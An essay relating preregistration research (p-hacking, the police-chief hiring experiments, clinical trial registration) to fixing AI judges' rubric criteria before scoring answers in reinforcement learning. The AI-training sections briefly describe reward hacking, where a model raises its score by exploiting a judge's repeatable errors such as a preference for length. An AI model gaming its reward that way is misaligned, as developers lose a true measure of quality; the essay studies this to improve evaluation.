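# What preregistration research teaches about precommitted evaluation criteria for AI training

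## Flexible judgment in science and in AI training

In preregistration, researchers deposit a time-stamped plan of a study before they collect or analyze the data. Clinical medicine took it up first, and the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Psychology and other social sciences followed in the 2010s, during the replication crisis. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recounts the best-known effort to repeat a set of psychology studies, in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the repeat studies did. Researchers had always been free to choose how to analyze a study after seeing its results, and much of the blame fell on that freedom.

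AI training now allows the same kind of freedom. Developers often have one language model, called an AI judge, score the answers of another, and they train the second model to score higher. If the judge sets its standard for a good answer while reading one, that standard can end up fitting whatever answer it was given. Precommitment, which means fixing the criteria before seeing what will be judged, is the obvious practice to borrow from science. How well it works in AI training depends on which freedom the commitment removes and who else can respond to it.

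### Flexibility without dishonesty

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, reported an experiment in which 20 undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.040), meaning it passed a test that chance patterns should pass no more than 5% of the time.

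Every statement in that report was true, but it left out that the experiment had 34 participants and a third song, that the participants answered about a dozen questions, and that the researchers checked for significance after roughly every ten people. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

The three psychologists called these choices researcher degrees of freedom. A more general name is analytic flexibility, the freedom to choose among defensible analyses, outcomes or criteria after seeing the results. In roughly 30 articles from one leading journal, the psychologists found that researchers used different rules to discard reaction times that were too fast to be genuine. Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, while others dropped everything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. A researcher can justify any of these rules, because none of them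 is wrong.

They then simulated 15,000 studies of effects that did not exist. The false positive rate was 9.5% when a researcher could choose between two related outcome measures or their average, 7.7% when they could add ten participants per group if the first result was not significant, 11.7% when they could choose whether to control for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three conditions. When the researcher could do all four, the rate was 61%.

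Trying or selecting analyses until a result passes the significance threshold is called p-hacking. Simmons and colleagues (2011) traced it to ambiguity about the right analysis combined with a wish for a significant result. In *Pre-registration*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2021) gave the example of participants who fail an attention check at the end of a long experiment. A researcher could reasonably exclude them because they weren't paying attention, or keep them because exclusion might remove more people from one condition than from another. A researcher who runs the analysis both ways will tend to conclude, sincerely, that the version with the significant result was the better one.

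Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, showed that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. Let $y$ be the data, $\phi$ the analytic choices (which cases to exclude, what to control for, which groups to compare) and $T$ the resulting test. Someone who fishes for significance computes $T(y;\phi_j)$ for many $\phi_j$ and reports the best result, while someone who preregisters fixes $\phi$ beforehand and computes $T(y;\phi)$. Gelman and Loken think that many researchers instead compute a single test $T(y;\phi(y))$, in which the choices depend on the data even though the researcher makes them only once.

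One of Gelman and Loken's examples was a paper by the psychologists Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy denied having searched their data for a significant result, and Gelman and Loken accepted this. But an effect for pink alone, or for red alone, would have fitted the theory just as well. Beall and Tracy also counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days, while another paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and discarded the rest. Each such choice can look like the only sensible one to a researcher who sees only one data set. But a p-value describes how often chance would produce a result this strong across all the data sets the study could have produced, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with the others.

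An AI judge that reads and scores an answer only once is in much the same position. It leaves no trace of a search because it didn't do one. Its criteria may still be a function of the answer, $\phi(y)$, and it might have applied different criteria to a different answer.

### What flexibility is worth

In the simplest case, there is no effect, and a researcher runs $k$ independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. All $k$ tests come out negative with probability $0.95^k$, so the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^k$. This is about 23% for 5 tests and about 64% for 20 tests.

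Suppose an AI judge compares two equally good answers, A and B, and has five criteria to choose from. Each criterion measures quality with some error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. If the judge scores both answers on a criterion fixed beforehand, neither has an advantage. But if it scores B on a fixed criterion and A on whichever of the five gives A the highest score, the error in A's score is the largest of five draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest of $n$ draws has density $nF(v)^{n-1}f(v)$, where $f$ and $F$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a single draw. For $n = 5$ the mean is 1.16, so A's score is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high. A also beats B five times in six instead of one time in two, because each of the six draws is equally likely to be the highest and five of them belong to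 A.

| Tests or criteria to choose from | Chance of at least one false positive | Average gain for the favored answer, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |

Most of the judge's gain comes early: two criteria already give about half of what five do.

Both calculations assume independence, and positive correlation lowers both results. Two outcome measures that correlate perfectly amount to one measure, so testing both leaves the false-positive rate at 5%. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated researchers choosing among up to ten outcome measures. With ten uncorrelated measures, about 40% of the simulated studies gave a false positive, as the formula predicts, and the rate fell as the correlation rose.

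Suppose the errors of any two of the judge's criteria correlate at $\rho$. Each error then has a part that all the criteria share and a part specific to one criterion, with variance $1-\rho$. The judge can gain only from differences in the specific parts, so the gain becomes $1.16\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is about 0.82 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.52 at 0.8, and zero at 1. People who design scoring criteria usually try to avoid overlap, but criteria with little overlap give a flexible judge the most to gain from choosing among them.

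These figures also describe a bad case, in which there is nothing real to find. The judge's gain is a version of what the decision analysts Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an example with three options, where the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart.

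*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* makes a similar argument about science. It models researchers who allow themselves two to eight attempts at a significant result. The extra attempts produce false positives, but they also help detect real effects, which offsets much of the increase in false positives unless true effects are rare in the field. If this is right, p-hacking explains less of the replication crisis than many reformers suppose. The argument is less reassuring for AI training, which often compares several answers from the same model to the same prompt. Those answers are probably often close in quality, and a flexible standard has the most influence on which answer wins when they are close.

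### Three forms of commitment

In 2011, Simmons and colleagues mainly recommended disclosure rather than preregistration. They wanted authors to list every variable and condition, and to report results with and without their exclusions and adjustments. By 2021 they wanted researchers to settle the key analysis before collecting any data.

According to Simmons and colleagues, a preregistration typically states the hypothesis, the independent variables, the outcome measures, the control variables, how the researchers will determine the sample size, which observations they will exclude, and the exact specification of the main analysis. *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) adds that the document must be time-stamped and persistent, so that nobody can change it without leaving a record. This prevents researchers from changing the analysis unnoticed. They may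 still explore their data if they label the results as exploratory, and they may depart from the plan if they say so.

A short registration can leave the researcher free to decide later how to calculate the outcome. If the plan names the outcome only as "a measure of mood", the researcher can subtract all the negative feelings from all the positive ones, use one feeling of each kind, or average the positive ones. Simmons and colleagues would have the plan define the score as the answer to a question about current happiness minus the answer to a question about current sadness, each on a seven-point scale. A pre-analysis plan, the economists' term for a detailed document that fixes the outcomes, statistical models and tests in advance, removes the freedom of interpretation that a vague registration leaves.

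Neither document controls what happens to a finished study. A journal can reject a dull result, and the researchers can choose not to submit it. Reviewers assess a Registered Report on its plan, and the journal accepts it in principle before the results exist, which removes the freedom to base publication on the outcome. Binney and colleagues rate an ordinary deposited plan as low on the control of both researcher bias and publication bias, and a standard Registered Report as high on both. But a Registered Report allows less flexibility while the study is under way.

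Some statisticians doubt that commitment deserves so much credit. Gelman and Loken wrote that for most of their own projects preregistration "hardly seems possible", because they had formed their most important hypotheses by looking at the data, and because they often work with election and polling data that others have already analyzed many times. They saw a better case for preregistration in psychology, where new data are usually easy to get. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects that a plan can be statistically faulty, in which case following it strictly produces an invalid analysis. This seems correct, and it limits what any precommitment can achieve. A time stamp is evidence that the standard did not change after the results came in, but not that the standard was good.

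### From a judge's score to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. This cycle repeats over many prompts. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a mechanical check, such as whether the final number is correct or the code passes its tests. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* credits such rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning models.

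Medical advice and creative writing have no such check. Many answers can be good, so comparing an answer word by word with a reference answer is a poor measure of its quality. An older approach trains a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. This works for any subject, but it combines everything people care about into one preference, and the reward model can learn to favor incidental features such as length or formatting.

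Developers can also use an AI judge, a capable language model prompted to compare two answers or grade one. The judge often scores answers against a rubric, a list of weighted written criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls for rubric criteria that are explicit, organized, separable from one another and open to independent checking. In HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation.

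Wolfe describes a training method called Rubrics as Rewards. For each prompt, a language model with access to a reference answer writes 7 to 20 criteria and assigns each a weight. In the version called explicit aggregation, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For example, a much shortened rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for naming the warning signs and 2 for plain language. An answer that advises emergency care in plain language but doesn't name the warning signs would earn 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7. If the model being trained produced this answer and another that earned 0.3, training would shift it toward the first.

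In the other version, implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole list of criteria with their weights and gives a single overall score. The main experiments Wolfe reports used this version, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. This matters for precommitment because, although the criteria are fixed, the judge can still let a strong point count for more in one answer than in another. In Gelman and Loken's notation, part of $\phi$ still depends on $y$. Explicit aggregation prevents this reweighting, but the judge must still interpret the words of each criterion.

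AI judges also have biases that no rubric removes entirely. They tend to favor longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves, and they grade poorly on problems they cannot solve. A judge's written reasons may also be rationalizations of a preference it already had. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) studies two defenses. In the first, the judge scores each candidate separately on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the second, the judge collects notes with cited evidence, which it cannot edit afterwards, and then scores from the notes alone. The second defense fixes the evidence before the verdict, which is a weaker commitment than fixing the criteria before the judge reads the answer. Only fixing the criteria directly addresses principle drift, the shift of a judge's criteria toward the answer it has just read.

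### Who commits and who adapts

For people who *evaluate* AI systems, preregistration carries over almost unchanged. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment to test whether language models show anchoring, a human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it. The versions differed in the model family, the system prompt, the handling of outliers and a few other reasonable choices. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers mostly don't face the expense that keeps psychologists from trying everything. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to fix in advance the exact prompt and version of any model used as a judge, and a rule for when judges disagree.

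Some evaluators already work this way. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its pass marks, prompts and scoring scripts in a version-controlled file before generating any data, noting that criteria in ordinary language are easy to reword after an inconvenient result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) went further. After a pilot on 14 existing models, it registered its protocol on March 25, 2026 and applied it to six models released later, so nobody could have tuned the protocol to those models' answers.

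In all these cases, the person who commits to the plan is also the person who might be tempted to bend it, which is the situation preregistration was designed for. In training, the developer or the judge makes the commitment, but the model being trained adapts to it over many updates.

Let $y_\theta$ be the answers of a model with parameters $\theta$. Precommitment fixes $\phi$, so the criteria no longer depend on the answers. Training then changes $\theta$ to raise $T(y_\theta;\phi)$, which makes the answers depend on the criteria. This dependence is the purpose of training, but it has no real counterpart in the studies above. For example, the women in Beall and Tracy's samples did not choose their shirts based on how the data would be analyzed.

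The earlier arithmetic also applies when one criterion, fixed in advance, is used to score five equally good answers. If the scores contain independent errors, the highest score will be too high by 1.16 standard deviations on average, the same as before, so fixing the criterion does nothing to reduce this error. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that this kind of selection never produces a negative expected error when the individual estimates are unbiased.

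Training differs from this toy case because random scoring errors tend to average out over many updates, so the model can't learn much from them. It can learn from errors that repeat, such as a judge's preference for long answers. Optimization pressure, the push in training toward whatever raises the score, acts on both real quality and repeatable errors. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises without a matching gain in what the developers wanted to measure.

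A judge can keep its commitment fully and still pass on its own errors. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined judges that solve a task and commit to their own answer before they score anyone else's. On a task where the judge's own answer was wrong, the candidates under optimization converged in one run on exactly the judge's score. As a precaution that takes little effort, Gozel suggests having the judge solve the tasks beforehand and grading its answers with checks it never sees. Agreement among several judges is a weaker safeguard. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people.

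The difference also affects how to judge revisions to the criteria. Readers have good reason to be suspicious when a researcher changes the main outcome of a clinical trial after seeing the data. A developer who rewrites a badly worded criterion because a model has learned to exploit it may be fixing the measurement. But a developer who rewrites the rubric because the new model scored disappointingly is doing what preregistration was meant to stop. The two revisions can look the same to outsiders, so telling them apart requires a record of what changed and why, and a measure of quality that the model was not trained to satisfy.

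## Hiring experiments in which criteria were fixed before the candidate was known

Hiring is a simple setting for studying precommitment, because a candidate's record already exists and can't change in response to the evaluator's criteria. If $x_j$ is the candidate's score on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight the evaluator gives it, the overall rating is $\sum_j w_j x_j$. Suppose a candidate for police chief scores 9 out of 10 for education and 3 for street experience. If two evaluators agree on those scores but one puts 70% of the weight on education and the other 40%, with the rest on street experience, their ratings are 7.2 and 5.4.

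An evaluator who chooses the weights after seeing the candidate can therefore favor one person over another without misjudging either. Choosing the weights first prevents this, but the evaluator can still score each $x_j$ generously or harshly.

### The police chief experiments

*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) tested whether evaluators shift the weight they give to criteria in this way. In Experiment 1, 73 students each assessed a male or female candidate for police chief. The candidate had either a good education and little street experience, or the reverse. The students rated education as more important when the male candidate had it than when he lacked it.

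The evaluators did not adjust their criteria in the same way for women, according to the account in *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020). The candidate's gender also had no effect on how evaluators perceived the candidate's traits, so it changed $w_j$ but not $x_j$. Evaluators who shifted their criteria toward men also tended to see themselves as more objective, which fits the earlier point that flexible judgment doesn't require dishonesty.

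If the bias is in the weights, fixing the weights first should remove it. Experiment 3 tested this with 117 people, half of whom rated the importance of the criteria before reading about the candidate. The male evaluators gave these average ratings:

| Male evaluators | Male candidate | Female candidate | Male advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commitment | 6.06 | 4.53 | 1.53 |
| With commitment | 5.07 | 5.31 | −0.24 |

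Committing to criteria beforehand lowered the man's rating by 0.99 and raised the woman's by 0.78. The evaluators still gave the overall rating themselves, so the commitment could work only to the extent that they kept to it.

The statistical support for this is weak. The result depends on a three-way interaction (p = 0.04), in which commitment changed the gap between male and female candidates differently for male and female evaluators. Dividing participants by evaluator gender, candidate gender and condition gives eight groups of about 15 people each. Even if the true effect were as large as the observed one, a replication with the same sample size would reach significance only about 54% of the time, because the original result barely passed the threshold.

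A design with three factors also has seven effects to test: one for each factor, one for each pair, and one for all three together. By the earlier formula, seven independent tests give at least one false positive about 30% of the time when no real effect exists. That figure probably overstates the risk here, since Experiment 3 was meant to test commitment. But no registered plan shows whether Uhlmann and Cohen expected the effect to differ between male and female evaluators.

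### A replication without the commitment condition

Tierney and colleagues later ran a much larger study of hiring for the same job. They combined key materials from Experiment 1 of the 2005 paper and Study 3 of a 2007 paper by Uhlmann and Cohen. In the 2007 study, evaluators who were led to feel objective relied more on sexist beliefs and stereotypes. Tierney and colleagues call their replication semi-independent because Uhlmann was a coauthor.

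The original pattern did not replicate. Male evaluators favored the female candidate by 0.128 standard deviations, and the preference was stronger when the experimenters had made them feel objective. Female evaluators showed no consistent preference (0.018 standard deviations in favor of the man). Some analyses found that female evaluators discriminated against women, but this result did not hold in alternative analyses.

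The candidate's gender had no overall effect on the hiring criteria either. Evaluators who saw themselves as highly objective did shift their criteria, but toward those that suited the female candidate. This is the original mechanism in the opposite direction, though it appeared in only one subgroup of a study that tested many effects.

Tierney and colleagues asked 194 forecasters to predict the results, and 184 wrongly expected male evaluators to discriminate against women. Tierney's team had not preregistered the analysis behind this count, but the error was so common that the exact analysis probably matters little.

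The original results may have been false positives from small samples, or evaluators may have changed in the 15 years or so between the experiments. Tierney and colleagues found the most support for the idea that participants now recognize such experiments and try not to look sexist. People who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favor women, as were people who strongly rejected sexist beliefs. Men also became less favorable to the female candidate after an exercise that threatened their self-image. Tierney and colleagues suggest that the threat counteracted men's fear of appearing sexist, but they call this explanation highly speculative.

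Tierney and colleagues did not repeat Experiment 3 of the 2005 paper, in which half the evaluators rated the criteria first, so their replication does not test the effect of commitment. It does cast doubt on the bias that commitment was supposed to remove. If male evaluators no longer favor men, a repeat of Experiment 3 could find no benefit from commitment even if the original explanation was right.

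A more informative test would use evaluators known to favor women and check whether commitment removes that preference as well. The argument for fixing the weights doesn't depend on which candidate the evaluator prefers, so commitment should work against a preference for either sex.

### Committing to a research method

Experiments on how people judge scientific studies provide better evidence for commitment. In Study 6 of the doctoral dissertation *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019), participants evaluated studies of whether home care or day care is better for children. Some studies used random assignment, in which chance decides which kind of care each child receives. Others used statistical matching, in which researchers compare children who are similar in other ways. Some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before they learned what the studies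 had found.

Participants who had not committed rejected the methods and findings of a study that contradicted their beliefs about child care. Ebersole found no relation between initial beliefs and evaluations of the evidence among participants who had committed. Those who had committed also changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence.

As with the weights given to hiring criteria, either method is defensible, so people can easily choose the one that produced the answer they like. Someone who has already said which method is better would have to contradict themselves to switch.

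Ebersole had preregistered the prediction about commitment. Tierney and colleagues later reanalyzed the data and got the same result, which supports the analysis but isn't a second experiment. They also used the data to compare theories of why people favor some studies over others. They preregistered these comparisons, but only after Ebersole had collected the data, so the comparisons deserve less confidence than the original test.

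The later analyses focused on parents and prospective parents who believed that home care was better but used day care or expected to. These people expected one result but hoped for the opposite. An experiment published in 2011 had found that they favored whichever method made day care look harmless. In Ebersole's much larger sample, they instead favored the method that supported their belief that home care was better. Actual parents were no more biased than prospective ones, although they had more at stake.

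The data showed no influence of hopes, so there was none for commitment to reduce. The experiment therefore supports commitment as a remedy for people who judge evidence by what they already believe. It provides less evidence about whether commitment helps people who want a particular result, as researchers who preregister often do.

The other experiments in the dissertation help explain why the order matters. Participants reported a prediction of their performance on difficult anagrams either before or after working on them. Those who predicted beforehand made less accurate predictions and revised their opinion of their verbal ability more. Ebersole attributed the greater revision to the larger gap between prediction and result. Changes in how people remembered their earlier opinion of their ability did not seem to explain it. A "prediction" made afterwards tends to move toward the actual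 result, which leaves the person little reason to learn from that result.

Commitment can also do harm, depending on what people commit to. In another experiment, people who wrote down an initial estimate before receiving more information ended up with less accurate beliefs, apparently because they wanted to remain consistent. Ebersole's anagram participants also committed to an estimate but benefited, perhaps because the task tested their predictions, since the effect was strongest for participants who tested them directly. A judge is probably safer committing to a standard and leaving the verdict open.

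An alternative is to hide the information that might influence the judge. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) supports this approach for politically sensitive research. Blinding can work even if the judge is unwilling to keep a commitment, but only if the judge can do without the hidden information. For example, an evaluator can assess a candidate without knowing their gender, but not without reading their record.

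### Fixed categories and uneven scores

Real hiring committees often use rubrics. Blair-Loy, Mayorova and colleagues (2022) studied an engineering department at a research university that adopted one for four years of faculty searches. Professors rated 62 semifinalists, 32 women and 30 men, in six categories on a scale from 0 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Each candidate received scores from between 6 and 21 professors. The averages were:

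| Category | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Research impact | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Teaching ability | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Contributions to diversity | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Potential for collaboration | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Overall impression | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The differences in scores for productivity, impact and contributions to diversity were statistically significant. They don't establish bias on their own, because the male and female candidates might have had different records. Blair-Loy and colleagues therefore compared the productivity scores with figures they could check independently.

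The men had published 16.8 articles on average and the women 16.7. Among candidates with the same number of articles and years since their doctorate, women still scored 0.36 points lower for productivity. Blair-Loy and colleagues repeated the comparison with the H-index, the largest number $h$ for which a researcher has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each. The gap was about 0.7 points at the lowest H-indices and closed only at an H-index of 17.5, well above the sample average of 12.4.

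The written comments followed a similar pattern. Half of the women received at least one negative comment, compared with 25% of the men. Words such as "outstanding" appeared in comments on 32% of the men and 9% of the women.

Blair-Loy and colleagues interpret the gap in scores as gender bias. That seems plausible, but some of the gap could reflect differences in the quality of candidates' articles and in how much they contributed to each one. The professors considered both, and a count of articles doesn't capture either. The H-index takes some account of influence, although Blair-Loy and colleagues note that earlier research has found it biased against women.

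The study also shows how hard it is to fix every choice in advance. The grant proposal behind it predicted that women would receive lower ratings than comparable men for both productivity and impact. Blair-Loy and colleagues then ran the detailed comparison only for productivity, because the impact scores did not correlate with either of their independent measures. The reason was sensible, but they could have known it only after looking at the data.

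In terms of the earlier formula, the department had fixed which $x_j$ the professors would score, but not the meaning of "excellent", and the professors disagreed more about the productivity of women than of men. The department had not fixed the weights either, since each professor gave an overall impression separately and the faculty then discussed the candidates as a whole. Blair-Loy and colleagues suggest that women's higher scores for contributions to diversity may have offset their lower research scores. Of the female semifinalists, 47% became finalists, compared with 37% of the men.

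The department hired one woman and eight men in the eight years before it adopted the rubric, and three women and six men in the four years afterwards. Blair-Loy and colleagues do not attribute the whole increase to the rubric, because other things may also have changed. Chance could also explain the difference, because the numbers are small. If the four women had been distributed at random among the 18 hires, three or more would have been in the later period about 29% of the time.

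### The case for a judge who commits first

In 2022, Blair-Loy and colleagues knew of only one study, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), showing that agreeing on criteria in advance reduces bias in evaluation. Universities and policy guides were already widely recommending hiring rubrics. The direct evidence for this recommendation was an interaction at p = 0.04, in a paper whose first experiment had failed to replicate in 2020.

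Ebersole's experiment is a better reason to expect commitment to help, although it is only one experiment and concerned judgments of research methods. The logical argument for fixing the weights first holds regardless of the hiring results, but it applies only if the evaluator uses those weights. It also doesn't show how much bias came from the weights in the first place, and an evaluator whose weights were already stable gains nothing from committing to them.

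Researchers have since applied the same reordering to AI judges, which write their criteria before reading the answer. The human evidence makes this worth trying, but it is too limited to predict how much it will help. The faculty searches also suggest that the judge's scores on each criterion need a separate check. Blair-Loy and colleagues recommend that every rubric include a "calibration category" that the organizers can also measure independently. If scores in that category differ between groups of candidates with the same measured record, the committee has reason to suspect that the other scores are uneven too.

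## Medical trials before and after compulsory registration

Participants in the hiring experiments mostly judged invented candidates. In clinical medicine, researchers have made advance commitments for thousands of real studies, and anyone can look these up in the registries. A trial normally has one or two primary outcomes, the measures used to judge whether the treatment worked, and a longer list of secondary outcomes that help to interpret them. Researchers name both when they register the trial.

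Registration became compulsory in stages. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring trials published in its members' journals to have been registered before the first patient enrolled. A 2007 US law then required the researchers behind many drug trials to register each trial within 21 days of its start.

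### Large heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. They searched its grants from 1970 to 2012 for randomized trials of drugs or dietary supplements in adults that had direct costs above $500,000 a year. The primary outcome had to be a cardiovascular risk factor, an event such as a heart attack, or death. They chose large trials because researchers often don't publish small trials with disappointing results. An earlier analysis had found that 97% of the institute's trials above that cost were published.

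Of the 55 trials that qualified, 30 were published before 2000, and 17 of those (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published in 2000 or later (8%) did. One trial in each group showed harm, and the rest showed no significant effect. Chance would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.0005). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

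The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present those measures as the main result, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is close to the earlier rate, so a free choice of outcome could account for nearly the whole drop. But nobody can check how often the earlier researchers used that freedom, because they left no public plan. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't identify a primary outcome at all.

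Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos. But 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.
- Drug companies might have become less involved. But companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favorable results more likely. (Earlier papers seldom disclosed such support, so a proper comparison is impossible.)
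- Better-run trials give more precise estimates, but precision should make real benefits easier to detect.
- The newer treatments might have been worse. Kaplan and Irvin thought this unlikely, because regulators had already approved all of them and researchers had studied nearly all of them before.
- Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less to add. Kaplan and Irvin accepted that this could explain part of the trend.

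The later trials may have tested less promising treatments, and this explanation deserves more weight than it received. Approval for one use doesn't show that a drug prevents heart attacks. The earlier trials tested beta-blockers after heart attacks and treatment for high blood pressure in the elderly, while the later ones included vitamin E, omega-3 fatty acids and an antibiotic.

The later trials also used fewer indirect measures, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery. By a rough sorting of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the earlier 30 used such a measure, compared with 4 of the later 25. Treatments can often improve these measures without preventing any deaths. However, the success rate also fell among trials that counted events or deaths, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. If the later trials had succeeded at the earlier rate for each type of outcome, about 13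 of the 25 would have shown a benefit, so the change in outcomes explains little of the drop.

Timing is a bigger problem for the causal claim. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov launched. Registration could still have discouraged the researchers from changing the primary outcome once the results came in, but it can't have shaped their original plans.

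The funding institute's role grew over the same years. Researchers initiated most of the early trials themselves, while the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones. A funder that helped choose the primary outcome is well placed to notice if the paper reports a different one.

Kaplan and Irvin wrote that they could not call the relationship causal. Some readers were less careful. The Incidental Economist's *Pre-registration of clinical trials is associated with fewer positive findings*, for example, presented the drop as strong evidence that registration is an essential reform. The drop is real and large, but so much else changed around 2000 that these 55 trials can't show how much of it registration caused.

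### Registered and unregistered trials side by side

Comparing trials from the same period avoids many of these problems. The Publication Plan's *Trial registration may be associated with reduced publication bias* (2015) summarizes a study of cardiovascular trials published in December 2012. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) extends the comparison to trials in every specialty published that month. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* covers acupuncture trials that specified a primary outcome.

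| Trials | Positive results, unregistered | Positive results, registered |
|---|---|---|
| 191 cardiovascular trials | 70% | 52% |
| 1,122 trials in all specialties | 61% | 52% |
| 169 acupuncture trials | 56% | 53% |

The gap is smaller outside cardiology, and for acupuncture it could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for sample size, funding and other trial features, Odutayo and colleagues found that registered trials were 13% less likely than unregistered ones to report a positive result (95% confidence interval 2% to 22%). They described this as little evidence of a difference.

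They also separated trials registered by about the time they started from trials registered later. Early registration was associated with 13% fewer positive results, and late registration with 12% fewer. If registration works by constraining researchers, early registration should have a larger effect. Perhaps more careful researchers are more likely both to register and to report disappointing results, in which case registration is a sign of a good trial but doesn't improve it.

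*Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* compared trials within 32 meta-analyses. Because each meta-analysis pools studies of one question, any difference in results is less likely to come from registered trials testing weaker treatments. Trials registered late or not at all tended to show larger benefits, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.81, but the confidence interval (0.65 to 1.02) just included 1, which would mean no difference.

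The strongest later support for registration comes from *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, in which Decker and Ottaviani (2023) looked for signs of p-hacking in results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov. They converted each p-value into a z-score, $z = -\Phi^{-1}(p/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. A p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, becomes 1.96, and smaller p-values give higher scores. If researchers report everything honestly, scores just above 1.96 should be about as common as scores just below it, because a drug's effect doesn't depend on the threshold.

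Among 1,206 drug trials registered after they had started, the density of primary-outcome scores was 54% higher just above the threshold for statistical significance than just below it. The 3,604 trials registered by their start date showed no significant jump at the threshold. The jump came mainly from trials registered late by more than a tenth of their duration, whose researchers had the most opportunity to look at data first. Secondary outcomes, which matter less to regulators and journals, showed no jump in either group.

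The difference also held when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials from the same sponsor, so it can't be explained only by some companies being more honest than others. They don't make a causal claim, since nobody assigned trials to register early or late. Only 9.5% of the eligible trials had posted an exact p-value, and those were larger and better designed than the rest. The test also detects only results that researchers have nudged past the significance threshold, and would miss a failed outcome that they have replaced with a clearly successful one.

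### How researchers switch an outcome

Replacing an outcome in this way without telling the reader is called outcome switching. Suppose researchers test a migraine drug on 200 people. Before the trial, they register one primary outcome, the number of days with migraine in the twelfth week. They also record pain severity, days off work, painkiller use and quality of life. They take all five measurements at both six and twelve weeks, which gives ten results.

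The drug has no significant effect on the number of migraine days at twelve weeks (p = 0.40), but pain severity at six weeks is lower in the group that took it (p = 0.03). The researchers' paper presents pain severity at six weeks as the primary outcome and reports migraine days only in a supplementary table or not at all. Every number in the paper is correct, but a reader would conclude that the drug had passed the test the researchers set for it.

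If the drug has no effect, the registered outcome has a 2.5% chance of significantly favoring it. This is half of the usual 5% because the other half of false positives favor the placebo. The chance that at least one of ten independent outcomes significantly favors the drug is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or about 22%. Correlation between the outcomes would lower this figure.

The migraine researchers promoted one outcome, demoted or dropped another, and changed the time of measurement. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, counts all of these changes, and the addition of an unregistered outcome, as outcome switching. If the migraine paper had disclosed the changes, readers could have treated the result on pain severity as something to test in another trial.

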